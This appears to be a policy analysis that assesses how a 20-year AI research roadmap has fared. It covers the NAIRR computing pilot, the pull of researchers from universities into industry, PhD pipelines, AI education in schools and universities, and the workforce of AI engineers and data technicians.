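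NSF instead started a smaller pilot in January 2024, using existing government computers and contributions from companies. According to *Unlocking AI Research Opportunities with the NSF NAIRR Pilot* (Atkins, Miller and Cuma, 2026), researchers submit proposals of less than three pages, and at least two reviewers read each one. A committee with a representative from every provider then matches the successful projects to resources. NSF reports that the pilot had supported more than 800 research projects by September 2026.

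Demand appears to have far exceeded supply. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, estimated in 2024 that projects had access to about 3.3 million hours on GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, or on nodes, computers that may hold several GPUs. OpenMined's *One Year In* puts requests at 100 million GPU hours. Even if every hour in CSET's estimate were on a six-GPU node, the supply would be only about 20 million GPU hours. The pilot added resources after CSET's count, so the actual shortage may have been smaller.

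OpenMined, a nonprofit partner in the pilot, took the 100 million figure as a sign that computing was available, and thought the real obstacle was data that researchers could not use for privacy reasons. But the figure measures requests, so it cannot show that computing was available. OpenMined also has an interest in the question because it makes software for working with private data. Still, its point about data supports the roadmap's broader list of resources.

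Gil co-chaired an NSF workshop on the subject in 2024. Gil and Jha (2024), in *Final Report of the 2024 NSF Workshop on Envisioning National Resources*, concluded that public investment had been insufficient and that access was very uneven between institutions. They also found that the public computers suited AI research poorly. By the roadmap's definition, much of the country's public computing was not AI-ready. AI researchers work toward frequent conference deadlines, but their jobs must wait in a queue on shared supercomputers. Applicants must describe their experiments in advance, even though the result of one often determines the next. Many groups therefore run their own small clusters, which graduate students spend their time fixing.

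On September 1, 2026, the San Diego Supercomputer Center announced that it would run a permanent operations center for NAIRR, with help from the Texas Advanced Computing Center. NSF is providing $35 million over five years for tasks such as building a single portal, training users and coordinating providers, according to UC San Diego's *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem* (2026). That is $7 million a year, about an eighth of what the task force wanted for operations. The money cannot be spent on research or new computers, according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*.

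Other programs will have to supply those. In July 2026, NSF announced $83 million for data systems that researchers can use alongside AI and computing, and in August it announced a $100 million program for regional hubs, in which states, universities, companies and philanthropies will work together to expand access to computing. Together with the operations center, these programs total $218 million, about a twelfth of the task force's cost estimate. That total excludes computers the government already owns and resources companies donate.

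### Public computing and company data centers

In 2024, CSET estimated that the pilot's government-funded machines had the combined power of about 5,000 H100s, then Nvidia's leading AI chip. That year xAI opened a data center in Memphis with about 100,000 H100s, and Meta said it planned to buy more than 350,000. One supercomputer, Summit, provided 87.5 percent of the pilot's computing power, and Oak Ridge National Laboratory shut it down that November.

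New funding buys few chips by these standards. According to Atkins and colleagues, Utah's public-private partnership is spending $50 million over five years on a supercomputer with 264 H200s, an improved version of the H100. At that price, the entire regional hubs program could pay for two machines. But the $50 million probably covers much more than the chips, and the hubs should also bring in money from states and companies.

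The gap is less serious for most academics than it appears from these numbers. Gil and Jha found that students do much of the academic research, on well-defined projects that need small or medium amounts of computing. Public computing can support that work, but not an attempt to match the leading companies. CSET estimated that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, would have taken the pilot's entire capacity for 64 days, leaving none for other projects.

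Researchers who study existing models need to examine and change them, but they can usually only send questions to commercial models over the internet. In August 2025, NSF committed $75 million and Nvidia $77 million to the Allen Institute for AI to develop fully open models for science. Funding open models may be a better use of public money than funding many small computing clusters, because any number of researchers can use the same model.

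### Paying for upkeep

Gil and Selman warned that maintaining public data is expensive and that successful repositories can end up in commercial hands. Their main example was Figshare, a site where scientists share data, which they mistakenly said Springer Nature had acquired once it became successful. Figshare's commercial backer was Digital Science, a separate company that began supporting it in 2012, soon after the site started. The two companies are easy to confuse because the Holtzbrinck publishing group owns Digital Science and is a major shareholder in Springer Nature.

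Freebase, an open knowledge graph that volunteers helped build, would have been a better example. Google bought the company behind it in 2010, used its data in the Google Knowledge Graph, and closed it in 2016. Because Freebase had an open license, volunteers could move some of its contents to Wikidata, a free knowledge graph run by the foundation behind Wikipedia.

An open license therefore gives some protection against a buyer, but it does not help when a grant runs out. NSF planned to fund Proto-OKN's graphs for three years and its connecting technology for two, with a possible two-year renewal for the technology only, according to UT Dallas' *Building the Prototype Open Knowledge Network (Proto-OKN)*. That is very short for a public reference work. A graph of services for homeless people may be useless a year after its last update. Gil and Selman suggested paying for upkeep with a mix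 of government, university, industry and charitable funding, but did not estimate the cost.

### Dependence on companies

NAIRR was supposed to reduce the advantage of large technology companies, but it also relies on them. Its partners include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, and some researchers receive credits for Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services, according to SDSC (2024). Students who learn on one company's cloud may keep using it once they have to pay. A company could also withdraw its support, and researchers may be reluctant to criticize a company whose help they need. Gil and Jha noted that academics already depended on "the goodwill of the industry" for some key resources.

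The government would struggle to do without these companies. The National Academies' *NSF Cyberinfrastructure in an Age of Change and Challenge* (2026) warns that the number of users and the cost of hardware are rising faster than public investment, and recommends partnerships with vendors. By renting, the government also avoids owning chips that soon become outdated. The pilot still offers some independence, since applicants who want only government-funded resources can ask to stay hidden from the company partners.

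This is a good answer for ordinary computing, because several companies sell similar services and a project can usually move between them. It is much weaker for research on the companies' own products. Someone studying whether a chatbot harms teenagers should not need its maker's permission, but only the maker can provide access to a closed model. Public computers and open models are most valuable for this kind of work, and NAIRR should give it priority on government-owned machines.

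## Keeping AI researchers in universities and training a workforce

Shared data and computing would remove one reason for professors to leave for companies. Gil and Selman also cited higher salaries, more potential collaborators and more support staff. They feared that departures would leave universities with too few people to teach AI, and later with too few new researchers. Students were already crowding into AI courses, and professors of law, medicine and the humanities wanted AI collaborators. Universities across the country were struggling to hire AI faculty, especially senior ones.

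### Remedies for the departures

The main remedy was the research centers, which would offer stable jobs, engineers and large teams to match some of what companies offer besides money. For people early in their careers, Gil and Selman proposed multi-year fellowships and "career initiation grants". They also wanted more resources for teaching faculty, which would help students even if researchers kept leaving.

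These proposals do little about pay. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, linked the publication records of 42,000 AI researchers to US Census Bureau data on their employers and earnings. The top 1 percent of publishing scientists in industry earn $1.5 million a year more than comparable academics, a gap that has grown fivefold since 2001. Closing it for 67 people would use up a research center's $100 million budget. The government could not have outbid industry for the best-paid researchers, so Gil and Selman were probably right not to propose trying. But without competitive pay, their proposals could only keep researchers who cared more about other things than money.

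### What the departures cost

Industry already employed most AI researchers when the roadmap came out. Its share rose from 48 percent in 2001 to 68 percent in 2019, according to *Attention and Money Is All You Need*, the Becker Friedman Institute's summary of the same study. The increase does not measure how many professors left, because people can also go into industry straight after their doctorates.

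Gofman and Jin (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, found 211 full or partial departures of AI faculty between 2004 and 2018, about 14 a year. Of these professors, 149 took industry jobs and 62 founded startups. The losses were probably worse than these numbers indicate. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021), a study of career paths, found that deep-learning researchers were much more likely than others to move to industry, and that companies tended to recruit influential researchers.

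To measure the effect on students, Gofman and Jin traced 504 AI startup founders who had graduated from 84 North American universities. When a university's losses of tenured AI professors rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much the losses typically varied), nearly 5 percent fewer AI founders graduated four to six years later. Their startups also raised about 20 percent less early funding. Departures in the three years before graduation had no significant effect, perhaps because those students had time to learn from the professors before they left. Startups in other areas of information technology showed no decline, so a general decline at the affected universities is an unlikely explanation.

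This is good evidence that professors teach students things they cannot easily learn from free online courses. It is weaker evidence for the roadmap's warning about future researchers, because Gofman and Jin found no sign that universities that lost professors attracted fewer winners of prestigious AI doctoral fellowships. The national supply of researchers also grew. In a fixed group of departments, the number of computer science doctorates rose by 50.6 percent between 2020 and 2025, according to the Computing Research Association's *Doctoral Programs*, part of its annual Taulbee Survey.

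The clearest loss was in published research. In *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026) compared authors whose papers a leading AI conference accepted with similar authors whose papers it rejected. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to a top company within one to three years by 2 to 6 percentage points. Researchers who moved then published less, depriving the public of an estimated 1,000 AI papers a year and 2,000 in other areas of computer science. Akcigit and colleagues also found that researchers who moved patented more but published less, which left other scientists less to learn from their work.

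### Where new PhDs go

For a while, universities seemed to be recovering. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) shows that the number of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada who took academic jobs rose from 79 in 2022 to 145 in 2024, while the number going into industry barely changed, from 280 to 288. Stanford HAI said this challenged the idea of a brain drain. But the numbers are small, and many of the academic jobs were probably temporary postdoctoral positions.

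The recovery may already be over. Across all computing fields, the share of new US PhDs going into academia fell from 40.1 percent in 2024 to 33.1 percent in 2025, while the share going into industry rose from 54.8 to 61.4 percent, according to the Computing Research Association.

Computing professors seldom leave for industry, which accounted for only 7.5 percent of the faculty departures that departments reported in 2025, according to the Computing Research Association's *Faculty Growth & Attrition*. Retirements and moves to other universities made up 77 percent. Hiring was the bigger problem. Of the reasons departments gave for unfilled positions, 46 percent were that candidates had turned them down, and only 21 percent were that they could not find the right person. The survey does not separate AI from the rest of computing or show where the candidates went, but it suggests that the roadmap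 was right to aim its fellowships and career-initiation grants at the start of a career.

Researchers have since received some help of this kind. In 2020 and 2021, the Computing Community Consortium and its parent organization used NSF money to pay more than 100 new computing PhDs to continue their research for two years, because universities had frozen hiring during the pandemic. The charity Schmidt Sciences now gives multi-year grants to AI researchers through its AI2050 program. Neither is the kind of permanent national program the roadmap proposed.

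### Grants and visas since 2025

Federal policy has since made academic careers riskier. NSF has canceled research grants, and in 2025 it initially offered only 1,000 graduate fellowships, about half the usual number, before adding 500 more. Some evidence suggests that young scientists reacted to the wider changes. In March 2025, economists surveyed 916 doctoral students and postdocs in biomedical laboratories about their career plans. According to AAU, the economists called the shift in those plans since the previous autumn an early warning for American science. AI researchers may be even quicker to leave academia because companies pay them so much more.

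Immigration policy matters at least as much, because international students earned about half of the computer science doctorates that US and Canadian departments reported in 2025. The US government has revoked student visas, and in September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B work visas for people hired from abroad, with no general exemption for universities. New enrollment in computer science doctoral programs fell by 15 percent that year, although the Computing Research Association reported that international applications had risen by 88 percent since 2022. Departments may have admitted fewer students because they were unsure of their funding, and some admitted students may have been unable to get visas.

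Gil and Selman had worried that American-trained PhDs would take jobs in Asia and Europe. In 2025, about 93 percent of new US computing PhDs whose location was known had stayed in the country.

### Working for a university and a company

Professors can work for a company while keeping their university jobs. At the University of Washington's Allen School, 19 of the 75 tenure-track faculty also work for companies such as Google Cloud, Meta and Nvidia, according to UIDP, a network of universities and companies. Ed Lazowska, a professor there, said the school had had "no significant problems" with these arrangements, and credited its procedures for protecting students. The Computing Research Association's *Breadth of Practices in Academia-Industry Relationships* (2025) recommends such appointments, along with internships and jointly designed courses, but warns of slow paperwork and conflicting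 timelines.

Joint appointments may do less to connect universities and industry than their supporters hope. Times Higher Education's *Dual appointments ‘fail to improve’ collaboration with industry* (2018) describes a study of 7,773 European researchers, in which those who also worked for companies were less likely to have partners outside academia. The study covered many fields, and AI may differ because AI companies do so much research themselves.

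For teaching, a part-time professor is better than none, and students may gain access to problems and equipment that the university lacks. But independent research on the harms of AI products still needs professors whom AI companies do not pay.

### AI in schools

Gil and Selman wanted AI education to begin in kindergarten, so that children would understand the technology's effects and some would choose it as a career. They called for free materials and training for teachers. AAAI had already started this work with the Computer Science Teachers Association, launching AI4K12 in 2018. Its guidelines organize the subject around five ideas, including how computers perceive the world and how they learn from data, and list what children should know at each stage of school.

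In April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order on AI education. It set up a task force under Michael Kratsios, who had spoken in support of federal basic research when the roadmap project began. The order also directed the Education Department to favor AI in its grants for teacher training, and created the Presidential AI Challenge, in which students and teachers use AI to address problems in their communities. Much of the money for training teachers, however, comes from companies. In July 2025, the American Federation of Teachers announced a $23 million academy that aims to reach 400,000 teachers in five years. Its funders are Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, which also hope to sell AI to schools.

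Schools have adopted AI much faster than they have learned to teach it. Stanford HAI reports that four out of five high school and college students use AI for schoolwork. Only half of middle and high schools have a policy on it, and just 6 percent of teachers call those policies clear. Using a chatbot to edit an essay is different from understanding how it works or being able to build one, which the 20-Year AI Roadmap called for students to learn. China and the United Arab Emirates made AI education compulsory in the 2025–26 school year.

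### Minors, certificates and ethics

Gil and Selman wanted universities to offer AI minors to undergraduates in every subject, with some courses that were not highly technical, because people in most professions would need to know something about AI. Several universities have taken similar steps. The University of Florida offers an AI certificate to undergraduates in all majors, and Ohio State requires AI training for everyone in the class of 2029 onward.

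Graduate students would take courses that professors from different fields design together, because such courses often lead to new research and change students' career plans. Working professionals could earn certificates, which would help employers without AI experts judge applicants, especially for jobs involving high-stakes decisions.

The number of master's graduates in fields related to AI software rose by 82 percent between 2022 and 2024, according to Stanford HAI, though the count includes majors as broad as computer programming. Georgia Tech, which has long run a low-cost online master's in computer science, produced the most. Certificates have multiplied too, but they follow no common standard, and some come from the companies whose products they cover. OpenAI said in 2025 that it would certify 10 million Americans by 2030. An employer who wants to know whether a nurse can spot a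 chatbot's mistakes might prefer a certificate from an organization that doesn't make the chatbot.

The roadmap recommends teaching ethics within ordinary computing courses because ethics applies to every part of computing. Harvard was already doing this. Philosophers there teach sessions in computer science classes, so students might discuss privacy in the course where they learn to build databases. *Computer Science Curricula 2023*, which AAAI wrote with two other computing societies, also includes social and ethical issues in most technical subjects.

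### AI safety engineering and other mixed fields

Gil and Selman also proposed programs that combine AI with subjects such as law, medicine or environmental science. They argued that people learn more easily when new ideas build on what they already know, so a law student might learn about machine learning through cases about biased hiring software. Students would also need clear career paths, because few employers advertise jobs that combine these fields.

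In their March summary, Gil and Selman gave priority to encouraging AI safety engineering, along with AI policy and law. They understood safety engineering as making AI systems reliable, resistant to failure and easy to monitor and control, with help from industrial and systems engineers. This is closer to aircraft and factory safety than to later research on whether an AI system might deceive its developers, although that research also depends on monitoring and control.

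NSF began a $20 million research program on safe AI systems in 2023, with money from the charity Open Philanthropy. But much of the training in AI safety has happened outside degree programs. MATS, for example, pairs newcomers with experienced researchers for a few months and relies heavily on donations. Short programs can change their subjects faster than a university can approve a new degree, but they are less suited to teaching the systems engineering that Gil and Selman had in mind, which takes years to learn.

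### Wider recruitment

Gil and Selman wanted more women and minorities in AI, both to give them fair access to good careers and because the field was short of talent. Because many minority students attended high schools with no computer science courses, the 20-Year AI Roadmap proposed programs to prepare them for college. It also called for mentoring, childcare, flexible working hours and recruitment from less prominent universities.

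Women earned 23.6 percent of the computer science doctorates that departments reported in 2025, a share that has been flat for five years, according to the Computing Research Association. Departments recorded only 14 of the 1,909 doctorates as going to Black US residents, though information on race or residency was missing for 410 graduates. Universities may be doing somewhat better than companies. Akcigit and colleagues found that gender balance had improved more in academia, which is another reason to keep academic careers attractive.

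Federal policy now conflicts with much of this part of the roadmap. In January 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to end their diversity programs. In April, NSF said its efforts to widen participation must not favor some groups over others, and began canceling grants that did not fit its priorities, including many in science education. Some of the proposals could survive because they do not depend on race or sex. Childcare helps any parent, and a program for high schools without computer science courses could be open to all their students.

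### Engineers, technicians and retraining

The roadmap distinguishes AI engineers from AI technicians. Engineers understand the algorithms, run large computer systems and keep learning new tools. Technicians collect, clean and label data. A technician might mark where a voice assistant misunderstood someone, so that developers could use the correction for training. Gil and Selman thought companies and the new research centers would need many of both, and wanted online courses for adults who could not attend full-time.

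Community colleges have added programs for these jobs. Intel helped Arizona's Maricopa colleges start an AI associate degree in 2020, and in 2024 NSF gave $2.8 million to a group led by Miami Dade College that helps other colleges teach applied AI. Hands-on work seems important. *AI Education in a Mirror* (2025), an interview study of industry and university experts, describes company projects and competitions as ways to narrow the gap between courses and jobs.

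Gil and Selman also wanted to retrain people from shrinking technical occupations as AI engineers and technicians. They thought AI tutors could help by adapting lessons to what each worker already knew. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also called for rapid retraining of workers who lose their jobs to AI. Both plans assume the new jobs will last long enough to justify the training.

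### Has the shortage kept growing?

Gil and Selman expected the gap between the demand for AI experts and their supply to widen for decades. They have been right so far about senior researchers. The very high salaries that companies pay these researchers are strong evidence of a shortage, and the drop in new doctoral students could reduce the supply in the early 2030s.

The job market for engineers is more mixed. According to Lightcast's *Four Takeaways from the 2026 Stanford AI Index*, 2.6 percent of US job postings listed AI skills in 2025, up from the year before. But Stanford HAI reports that employment among the youngest software developers has fallen since 2024, while hiring for AI jobs has grown. AI can now do much of the routine coding that companies used to give to beginners, though automation is probably not the only cause of the fall. In a survey described in NTD's *Hiring Outlook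 for College Graduates Worst in 5 Years, US Employers Say* (2025), employers expected a weak market for graduates in general, and 61 percent said they were not replacing junior roles with AI.

In a fixed group of departments, the number of new computer science undergraduates fell by 12.9 percent in 2025, according to the Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025*. Bachelor's degrees still reached a record because those graduates had enrolled years earlier. The number of new majors across computing as a whole rose by 1.2 percent, so some students may be choosing newer computing degrees rather than leaving the field.

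The roadmap's plan to train large numbers of engineers needs revising. Employers want people who can design AI systems and catch their mistakes, and most people learn this by doing simpler work first. If companies stop hiring beginners, they may run short of experienced engineers later. Gil and Selman feared a similar shortage of researchers if universities lost their professors. Colleges could respond with longer apprenticeships in which students supervise AI on real projects.

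The roadmap's forecast was weakest for technicians. Companies still buy a great deal of labeled data, but they need fewer people for simple labeling because AI can do more of it. In September 2025, xAI laid off about 500 general data workers while planning a large expansion of its specialist staff. The next month, Mercor, which recruits doctors, lawyers and other professionals to write and grade training material, reached a valuation of $10 billion. Gil and Selman foresaw a need for technicians who could handle complex data in particular fields, but much of this work is temporary and requires expertise that takes years to acquire. AI companies may pay a laid-off accountant for her knowledge of tax law, but a short course in labeling pictures would not help her much.
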